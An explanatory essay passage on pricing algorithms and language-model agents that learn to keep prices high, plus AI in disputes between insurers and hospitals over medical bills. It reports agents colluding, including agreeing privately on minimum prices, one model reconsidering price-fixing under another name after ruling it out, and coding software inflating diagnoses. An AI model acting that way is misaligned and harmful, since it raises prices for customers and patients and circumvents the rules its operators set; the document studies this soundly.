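Here *π* is the profit the program has just earned, and max *Q*_next is the highest of its estimates for the situation it is now in. In an example with invented figures, both sellers charge $1.92, and one program estimates that cutting to $1.66 is worth $690. It tries the cut and earns $41. Its rival will probably now cut its price too, so the program's highest estimate for the new situation is only $640. The corrected estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 690 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 640), or about $684. If the program keeps trying the cut with the same result, the estimate falls towards $649. Earning $33.75 a period by staying at $1.92 for ever is worth 33.75/(1 − 0.95), or $675, so the program stops cutting once its estimate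 for the cut falls below that.

The programs began by choosing prices at random and did so less often over time. In the main experiment, they still chose randomly about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods. Random choices let a program discover how its rival responds to a price cut, but they also repeatedly disrupt any pattern the two have settled into. If both programs had responded to every cut with permanently low prices, a random cut would soon have left them stuck there. Calvano and colleagues never observed that strategy. In the strategies that survived, the programs punished a cut and then returned to high prices.

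To see the punishment directly, the researchers waited until the programs had settled down and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program cut its price to about $1.54 in the next period. The program that had been forced to cut also charged a low price in that period, even though its rival's last price had been high, so it had apparently learned to expect the punishment. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced that program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

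High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check this, the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible. The profit gain fell from 85% to little more than rounding prices to the 15 available values could produce. It also fell to 16% when the programs put little weight on the future (*δ* = 0.35). With the original settings, the profit gain was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

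### Language models that avoid price wars

Q-learning programs need a very long time to learn all this, but language models are trained on text that already describes price wars. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each copy received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, and the copies could communicate only through their prices.

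The researchers tried two sets of instructions that differed in only a few lines. One repeated the importance of profit and told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both. With the first, the sellers' combined profits came close to the monopoly level, and some pairs charged more than a monopolist would. With the second, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit gain was about 55%.

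When Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, agents with the first version of the prompt said yes in all 20 trials, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. A shopkeeper who writes "protect our profits" in a prompt may therefore raise prices without meaning to.

The agents' notes suggest why, as those with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars and less often about undercutting. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier moments in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about four cents on the scale of the table above. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that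 can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

The evidence that the language models punish each other is weaker than the evidence for Q-learning. With the first version of the instructions, a rival's price cut of ten cents was followed by a cut of about one cent in the next period, and with the second, by a cut of about a fifth of a cent. A rival wouldn't lose much from retaliation that mild. These figures come from ordinary price changes, not from a forced cut like the one Calvano and colleagues imposed. The models may be keeping prices high mainly to avoid a price war that their rival wouldn't start.

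The usual definition of collusion may not fit pricing algorithms. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Fish and colleagues use it for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level even when no strategy contains an explicit threat. Customers pay the same either way, but the distinction matters to anyone writing a rule against collusion.

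More capable models haven't solved the problem. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, which is the 43% profit gain calculated above. The median profit was $29.19, a profit gain of 60%.

Anthropic has tested what happens when pricing agents can also talk to each other. Its August 2026 report on multiagent systems describes a game in which three to eight agents, each pursuing its own profit, sold goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale. When they could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had already warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

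Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Identical prices don't prove collusion, since sellers of identical goods who competed fiercely would also charge the same price. But that price would be close to 10, so the evidence for collusion is how far above 10 the agents settled. Anthropic describes the result as collusion and connects it to how similarly copies of a model behave. That similarity hurt the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. They all betrayed one another at the same moment and lowered their own scores.

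### Sellers that are less alike

Real competitors often use different software and have different goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these differences one at a time. Most of their sellers were copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. "Patient" sellers were instructed to maximise profit over a long horizon, and "short-sighted" sellers over a short one.

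| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Patience matters because, in the earlier calculation, a seller with a *δ* below 0.39 will take the extra $7 now even if it expects retaliation. A patient rival then has little reason to keep its own price high. Information also matters, because a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when the rival has undercut it, so its threats to retaliate do little to deter undercutting.

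When Keppo and colleagues gave pricing agents actual time horizons, two short-sighted sellers priced competitively. Vaguer instructions about time may not have the same effect. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as before. Perhaps the instruction drew their attention to the future.

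A capability gap between the sellers barely changed the final price, but they took much longer to reach it. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

Sellers using the same model can still give it different instructions. Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent instructions about protecting profit and the other instructions about undercutting. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting instructions charged less and earned more than its rival. The firm earning less then has a reason to copy the other's instructions, and that escalation would benefit customers by lowering prices somewhat.

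Adding a third seller to Keppo and colleagues' market seems to have hurt customers, but the comparison is imperfect because the competitive price normally falls when another seller enters. With five sellers, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

### What happened at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to stations' *margins*, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it. German law requires stations to report their prices, so there was plenty of price data, but the stations didn't announce when they adopted the software.

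Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, describe in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) how the researchers identified stations that had adopted the software. They looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to the local weather. For each aspect, they found the week with the clearest break. If at least two of a station's breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted it as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

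Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software at the same time as it renovates or loses a competitor. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. A brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations, regardless of local conditions.

Using this method, Assad and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations with no local competitor. If the increase came simply from better demand predictions, or from some other change that a brand made across all its stations at the time, margins should have risen at those stations too.

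In markets with two or three fuel stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing algorithms. Clark and Ershov estimate that increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where none did. An earlier working paper by Assad found that in markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre (an illustrative figure), a 40% increase costs the driver about 3 cents more per litre.

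The stations' behaviour also somewhat resembles the punishment in the simulations. In markets where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, they were more likely than before to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. If every station matches every cut, none has much reason to cut first, though a driver might welcome the practice at a single station.

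This evidence is indirect. The researchers inferred who had adopted the software and don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software firms.

### Is the laboratory too slow and too tidy?

Critics often object that algorithms learn to collude too slowly to matter. In a typical case, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but the training doesn't carry over well to a new opponent. When the researchers paired programs that had learned with different partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the initial learning time.

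This objection largely doesn't apply to language models, because they don't need a long training period in the market. GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods, which is less than a year at one price change a day. Anthropic's agents needed three rounds when they could talk.

The other part of the objection is that laboratory sellers are too alike. Keppo and colleagues' results support it, since some differences between sellers cut the price increase by half or more. But differences in pricing technology can keep prices high. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* finds that online retailers with faster pricing systems quickly respond to slower rivals' price changes. In its model, prices can rise for every firm when just one adopts the faster technology.

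The two-seller example shows how this could work. Suppose a period is one day and both sellers charge $1.92. The slow seller can change its price once a day, while the fast one checks every hour and matches any cut. If the slow seller cuts to $1.66, it earns at a rate of $41 a day for one hour and $29 a day for the other 23, or about $30 in total, instead of the $34 it would have earned by keeping its price. Even an impatient seller with no algorithm can see that the cut would reduce its earnings.

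The objection is more convincing for markets with many sellers, or with firms that come and go. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and retaliation became mild. They also point out that rivals may not be able to tell whether a real price cut reflects lower costs or an attempt to take their customers. The risk therefore seems greatest where a few sellers can see each other's prices and respond quickly. Petrol stations fit that description well, as do sellers of some products on online marketplaces.

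### The law requires an agreement

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between rivals. A price-fixing agreement is illegal whether or not the companies use software to carry it out. But according to Clark and Ershov (2023), a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if the software learns to keep prices high.

The best-known American case involves RealPage, a shared supplier whose software recommends rents to landlords. By 2023, it faced more than 20 lawsuits claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Justice Department sued in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025 that would limit RealPage's use of competing landlords' private data. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the government's theory that sharing information makes coordination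 possible.

Two states have passed laws about shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade and bans coercing anyone to follow the prices they recommend. New York's 2025 law bars residential landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners and recommends what to charge.

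None of this clearly covers two petrol stations that each install their own software and watch each other's public prices, or two shopkeepers who each ask a language model to maximise profit. Neither pair has made an agreement or exchanged private data, and they may not even know that anything is wrong. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

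American officials have started to press companies on this. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", Fish and colleagues report. He added that a company can't claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Such warnings may make companies more careful, but they don't create an offence where there was no agreement.

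Lawmakers could instead prohibit certain pricing rules, such as automatically punishing a rival's price cut. This was impractical when human managers set prices, because the rules were in their heads. Clark and Ershov point out that an algorithm's rules are in its code, but a language model's pricing depends on billions of learned numbers and the wording of a prompt. A regulator would have to test how the model behaves, as Calvano and colleagues tested their pricing algorithms by forcing a price cut. Even then, a ban on punishment wouldn't cover sellers that keep prices high without threatening to punish price cuts.

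Other remedies don't require anyone to prove collusion. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, simulated a marketplace that shows customers more of the products whose sellers cut their prices. This made undercutting more rewarding and could benefit customers even when the sellers' algorithms would otherwise learn to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected the behaviour of GPT-5-mini, but a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to add them.

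Restricting the data that pricing algorithms use is harder when the data are public. Germany's public reporting of fuel prices gives pricing software both training data and a perfect view of competitors' prices. Drivers can use the same data to find the cheapest station, so hiding it from the algorithms could hurt drivers, even though the restriction is meant to help them.

### Sparing a rival or sparing its customers

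In a pricing contest, an agent that cares about everyone its actions affect can be safer than one that only maximises profit, depending on whose interests it gives the most weight. If one of the two sellers in the earlier example cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66, it would earn about $7 more that period, its rival would lose about $14, and customers would gain about $13.

If the agent shows restraint and passes up the price cut to spare its rival, customers lose nearly as much as the rival saves, and the three groups together are about $7 worse off. The agents in these experiments were told to make money, so they probably weren't being considerate. But an agent that was considerate towards its rival would charge the same high price. It might also give the same reason as Anthropic's agent did, that a price war hurts everyone, although that "everyone" leaves out the people who buy the goods.

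This makes a general instruction to cooperate, or to avoid conflict, risky for an agent that sets prices. The same instruction would be useful to agents fighting over a server, where a truce stops the damage and takes nothing from users. Developers who train agents to avoid conflict in one setting should check how the agents behave in the other. They also shouldn't rely on a single refusal, since Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing in the vending simulation and later considered it under another name.

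An agent can treat a rival decently without protecting the rival's profit margin. It can refuse to sabotage the rival's machine or lie about the rival's products, and still charge less. Customers benefit from both the honesty and the lower price. The rival may still lose money and even close, which could eventually leave customers with a single seller and a higher price. An agent that considered only this week's customers would miss that risk, but a seller that doesn't want to cut its price could also use it as an excuse.

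## Insurers' and hospitals' AI in disputes over medical bills

American hospitals and health insurers already use AI against each other in disputes over how much insurers should pay for patients' care. Patients usually can't go elsewhere and have to wait while the two sides argue.

The hospital and the insurer are on opposite sides, though each can say it is acting for patients. The hospital wants their treatment approved, and the insurer wants to hold down the premiums that they and their employers pay. But neither side's software takes instructions from the patient, who is a third party to most of the dispute.

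### From a doctor's request to a payment

For many planned treatments, the doctor must first ask the insurer for approval, called *prior authorisation*. After the treatment, the hospital translates the medical record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and these codes largely determine the bill. The insurer then pays the bill, pays a lower amount or refuses to pay. If the insurer refuses a request for approval or a bill, the doctor, hospital or patient can appeal. The patient pays any share of the bill that the insurance policy doesn't cover.

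Insurers use AI to check requests and bills against their rules. Doctors and hospitals use it to draft requests and appeals. They also use *AI scribes*, which listen to consultations and write the notes, and coding software, which then searches the notes and laboratory results for diagnoses the hospital can bill for.

Suppose Dana needs a hip replacement. The agreed price is $20,000, or $24,000 if she has a complication, and she pays 20% of it. Each step in this invented case uses a kind of software that companies already sell.

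| Stage | Hospital's side | Insurer's side | Effect on Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Software drafts the request from her record | Software finds no proof that she tried physiotherapy, and a clinician signs a denial | She waits |
| Appeal | Software finds the physiotherapy notes and drafts an appeal | A reviewer reverses the denial | She waits again; with no appeal, she would go without surgery or pay the full price |
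| Coding | Software notices a low blood count after surgery and adds anaemia as a complication | | Her share rises from $4,000 to $4,800 |
| Review of the bill | | Software sees that she had no transfusion and cuts the price to $20,000 | Her share falls back to $4,000 |
| Second appeal | Software drafts an appeal citing her blood tests | A reviewer accepts or rejects it | She doesn't know whether she owes another $800 |

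Dana sides with the hospital at first because she wants the surgery. Once she has had it, she would rather the insurer won, at least until she reaches any annual limit on what she has to pay.

According to survey results in an Undark article that POZ republished, 41% of people who had a prior authorisation request denied said the denial delayed their care, and more than a quarter said their health problem got worse as a result.

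### Adoption, denials and appeals

The best-known figures on insurers' use of AI come from a 2024 survey by state regulators of 93 large health insurers in 16 states. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), a summary of their *Health Affairs* article on the arms race in this field, reports that 84% of the insurers used AI for some operational purpose, 37% for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims. The insurers were answering their own regulators, so they had a reason to play down the more controversial uses. The figures are also two years old and probably too low now.

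Hospitals were adopting AI at about the same time. In an autumn 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital organisations, 60% were testing or using AI scribes and 45% software that codes bills by itself.

The best data on denials cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's traditional Medicare insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, uses figures that insurers must report to the government. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior approval, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

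That is about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million unchallenged denials. Most of the unchallenged denials might have been upheld, since people presumably appeal when they have a strong case. But if even one in ten would have been reversed, about 360,000 more requests were wrongly denied or lacked a document that someone could have supplied. These figures cover only requests made before treatment, not bills that insurers refused to pay.

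The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) estimates that each round of a prior authorisation request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor or hospital $20 to $30. The institute wrote the report after a private workshop with executives from both sides, technology companies, investors and federal agencies. If those costs apply to Medicare Advantage, one round for each of its requests would cost a total of $3 billion to $4 billion a year.

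### Are hospitals billing for sicker patients?

Insurers say that AI coding makes patients look sicker on paper. The most detailed evidence comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers that pay these bills. Its study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), covers hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

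Wennberg and colleagues then looked at anaemia after childbirth, a diagnosis that can raise the price of an admission. Doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which also appears on the bill, so the researchers could check whether transfusions had increased along with the diagnosis.

| Maternity admissions | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
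|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anaemia coding grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusion rates in the first group rose by half, although Wennberg and colleagues describe the rates as flat. The group's diagnosis rate tripled, but it started at half the other hospitals' rate, so some of the growth could be hospitals recording anaemia they used to leave out. That would explain a rise to about 8% but not to 12%. Milder anaemia doesn't need a transfusion, so the smaller rise in transfusions doesn't prove that the diagnoses were wrong.

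An audit gives stronger evidence against one hospital system, where the diagnosis rose from 2.9% of maternity admissions to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. However, an insurer ran the audit with its own obstetrician and chose one of the most extreme systems in the country.

The evidence that AI caused the change in coding is weaker than the evidence that coding changed. Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from timing and from press releases about hospitals buying the software, and don't compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. They also cite earlier studies that found the same upward drift between 2012 and 2019, when people did the coding. So the national estimate in BCBSA's *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, about $2.3 billion in extra spending, is better read as a guess about how much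 of the trend AI caused. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports a newer estimate from the association of $942 million over two years.

Some of the more direct evidence for the insurers' case comes from companies that sell AI to hospitals. PHTI cites a study, published with the scribe company Suki, of one hospital system before and after it adopted an AI scribe. Visits billed at the highest level rose by 5% and those at the next level by 7%, which brought in an extra $1,004 per clinician each month. Another vendor advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician. Vendors have a reason to exaggerate these gains because they use them to sell their products.

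Hospitals deny that they are overbilling. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. A standard measure of the severity of hospital patients' illnesses rose by about 5% from 2019 to 2024, but it is based on the codes hospitals submit, so more thorough coding would also raise it. Ageing and the move to outpatient care are a reasonable explanation for a slow national trend, but they don't explain why anaemia tripled in some maternity wards and not in others.

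The association also accuses insurers of doing the same thing when it earns them more money. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, and a commission that advises Congress found that insurers' coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments in 2025. Insurers have also told investors that their members are getting sicker.

Even accurate coding can raise costs. If insurers set the price of a complicated stay when hospitals recorded only half the complications, insurers will pay more for the same care once hospitals record all of them. PHTI's workshop participants generally supported lowering the prices to compensate.

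### Has each side's AI answered the other's?

Insurers seem to have adopted AI first. Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘AI arms race’ reshaping healthcare*, which relies on hospital executives' accounts, describes many hospitals as still catching up. Doctors have since started using chatbots to draft appeals in seconds. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI ‘arms race’*, Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted: "Their AI will deny our AI, and we'll go back and forth."

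At least one step in billing was clearly a response to the other side. PHTI reports that some insurers reacted to higher bills from AI coding by *downcoding*, which means using software to move a bill automatically to a cheaper code. AHA complains that insurers often do this without looking at the medical record, so hospitals have to appeal to get paid. Some insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators objected.

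Several participants in PHTI's workshop reported "bot wars" in prior authorisation, in which automated messages go back and forth over a single request. As in the standard contest model, cheaper messages may not reduce total spending if both sides send more of them. PHTI has so far found no evidence that AI has lowered the average cost per claim, including the price of the software. But the participants' accounts are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have published a count of messages per request.

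AI might also discourage hospitals from appealing. Some tools learn from an insurer's past decisions to predict which appeals will succeed. Mello and colleagues point out that this gives insurers a perverse incentive to reject appeals. If an insurer rejects nearly every appeal for a certain treatment, the hospital's software will learn to rate those appeals as not worth filing, even when the patient deserves the treatment.

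It is harder to show that either side has gained. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.4% of prior authorization requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. They received 1.7 requests per member in both 2019 and 2024. The share of denials that were appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and more than 80% of appeals succeeded throughout. These figures don't suggest a lasting gain for insurers or a surge in automated requests, but they stop in 2024, before much of the adoption of AI by hospitals. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* reports that CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital system, had 7% more denials in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year than a year earlier. CommonSpirit is only one system, and it may also have made more requests.

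Hospitals have probably gained in billing so far, if the insurers' figures are even roughly right. PHTI says the effect of downcoding isn't yet known.

Each side also expects to gain from AI. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, projects that AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA expects about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Both could be right, because some of the savings come from employing fewer people to do paperwork. They could also both gain at the expense of whoever pays the premiums, since an insurer that loses to hospitals one year can raise premiums the next.

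That seems to be happening already. AJMC (2026) reports that actuaries at 27 insurers ranked AI-assisted billing as the main thing pushing up costs for 2027. They work for insurers, so they may overestimate its effect. But if insurers build that estimate into premiums, members and employers pay for it even if it is wrong.

### Hospitals that fall behind

Hospitals can lose money to other hospitals as well as to insurers. Suppose two hospitals treat identical patients at the prices in Dana's example and code half of their admissions as complicated, so each gets $22,000 per admission on average. One buys coding software and starts coding 60% as complicated, which raises its average to $22,400. To keep its overall average at $22,000, the insurer cuts every price by 0.9%. The first hospital now gets about $22,200 and the second about $21,800.

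The second hospital has lost $200 per admission without changing anything, so it has a reason to buy the software too, as the second car dealer did. If it does, and the insurer cuts prices again, both hospitals are back at $22,000, less the cost of the software.

PHTI expects insurers' across-the-board cuts to fall hardest on hospitals and doctors' practices without AI, which tend to be smaller, independent or rural. If such a hospital closes or drops services, its patients have to travel further for care.

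### What patients stand to gain

Much of the conflict in prior authorisation is about missing paperwork, and AI is good at handling paperwork. Insurers already approve over 90% of Medicare Advantage requests, so software could approve most of them while the patient is still in the consulting room. PHTI gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 physiotherapy sessions when the guideline supports 12. The software can immediately show that the insurer would approve 12 and list the information the insurer needs to consider the other six.

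Early results are promising, although they come from the companies involved. UnitedHealth's Optum Rx tested automated prior authorisation for medicines with the Cleveland Clinic and reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals. Both sides used one system, so they had less to dispute than in an arms race, which would be expected to increase appeals.

Patients may gain most from help with appeals. Mello and colleagues attribute the low appeal rate partly to letters that patients struggle to understand. A chatbot can explain the letter and draft a reply, and Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, encourages readers of *TIME* to use one. Because four in five appeals succeed, filing more probably corrects many mistakes. Unlike a dealer's repeated sales messages, these appeals give the person deciding the case information they need.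 They would become less useful if people also used AI to appeal correct denials.

PHTI cites estimates that prior authorisation cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, which helps to keep premiums down. Some of the treatments it stops would have done patients no good. An AI that got every request approved would be good for hospitals but not for the people who pay premiums.

### Rules about who may say no

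Several rules are meant to keep a person in charge of denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can still use AI to sort and approve requests. This distinction makes sense from the point of view of patients, who can go without treatment after a wrong denial, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

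A clinician's signature doesn't guarantee a proper review. If AI has selected the evidence and written a summary that recommends denial, a busy clinician may simply agree with it. Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to attest that clinicians judge complex requests without an AI-written summary. They accept that this would give up some of the time AI saves.

Outsiders can't easily check the software either. The US Food and Drug Administration must test algorithms that hospitals use to diagnose and treat patients, but algorithms that decide coverage usually face no such testing, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026). Insurers also protect their coverage algorithms as trade secrets. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that algorithms denied them coverage without human oversight.

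Federal rules for several kinds of plan, including Medicare Advantage, set deadlines of 72 hours for urgent prior authorisation requests and seven days for others. The deadlines limit how long each round takes but not how many rounds a patient goes through. In 2026, lawmakers in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI. Like the California law, these bills limit what insurers can do. Hospitals' coding software has to follow the ordinary rules on honest billing, and PHTI suggests also requiring hospitals to disclose when AI helped to code a medical bill.

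### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR began requiring it in six states for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so. A clinician must review every denial, as in California.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a payment, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. To discourage wrongful denials, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But in traditional Medicare's earlier prior authorisation programmes, only 6.4% of denials led to an appeal in 2022, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, a company would keep its payment for about 98% of denials. Medicare also cuts pay for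 low scores on quality, but only by 5% to 10%, according to EFF, a digital rights group that obtained the programme's records through a lawsuit.

Two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months. Traditional Medicare denied about 144,000 nationwide in fiscal 2024. By contrast, the company running the programme in Texas approves 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. That leaves 16% denied, compared with 22.9% in Medicare's existing programmes, which cover different procedures. The clinician requirement seems to matter, since approvals rose only after a physician's review.

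The delays are better documented than the wrongful denials. In April 2026, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks to get approved. The hospitals dislike the programme, and a senator who opposes it published their figures. But Medicare described similar problems in its letters to the companies. In February, the New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company hadn't sent any decision letters.

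Most of these are administrative failures, not bad judgments by AI, and they may become less common as the companies gain experience. But the incentive to deny will remain because it is in the contract. The letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed.

In July 2026, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the pilot by 50 votes to 46. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on December 11, so Congress will soon have another chance to stop it.

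## Whether an agent should weigh people outside the deal

In the dispute over Dana's hip replacement, the hospital's and insurer's software both affected what she paid and how long she waited, but neither represented her. A developer could still instruct such software to give her interests some weight. Developers already have rules on how their models should treat people the models don't represent, and lawyers have worked under similar rules for decades. It is harder to say what should happen when one side's agent holds back for her sake and the other side's doesn't.

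### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its model to think and behave. The January 2026 version says that, in a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but shouldn't represent that party's interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals, and not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's, since it rules out even white lies.

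Suppose Claude is selling a car for North, the dealer from the earlier examples, and North would accept $31,000. If the shopper asks for North's lowest price, Claude can decline to answer. It can also ask for $34,000 and give honest reasons why the car is worth that much, but it can't invent another buyer. It doesn't have to warn the shopper that she is about to pay more than North would accept. The constitution doesn't specify how much of North's money Claude may give up for someone else's sake.

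OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its models, has a similar default. Models shouldn't mislead users, developers or third parties, but a developer or user can override this with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI wants the chatbot to comply. The document adds that misleading people with a model's output may break OpenAI's usage policies, so OpenAI could still act against the developer's account.

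In another of OpenAI's examples, a car dealer's chatbot rightly refuses a customer's order to sell her a car for $1. The dealer is the "developer" and the customer is the "user", so the model serves her too, but the dealer's instructions outrank hers. If she sends her own AI assistant instead, the dealer's software might pass the assistant's messages to the model as a user's words or as outside data with no authority. Either way, the default against misleading people covers her unless the dealer overrides it.

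OpenAI gives models less room than Anthropic does to protect outsiders on their own initiative. It tells them to prefer actions that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible, and tells them not to enforce morality or pursue any goal that their instructions don't imply. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first raising ethical questions. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

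However, OpenAI's models should assume that users have a weak preference for kindness and the general flourishing of humanity, unless they have evidence to the contrary. So a model could avoid harming people outside the deal because its principal would probably want that. Any conflicting instruction overrides this assumption, and an instruction to win as much as possible might count as one. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries of those changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention the treatment of third parties.

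### What lawyers may say for a client

Anthropic has apparently asked law firms for help with this problem. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that the company wanted to know how lawyers push a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of that report, the agents might haggle over a purchase, settle a dispute with customer service or negotiate a better salary offer. Anthropic had looked at having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and its rules. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

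A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, and that the company declined to comment. All of this comes from a few anonymous sources, and neither account reports what the law firms advised.

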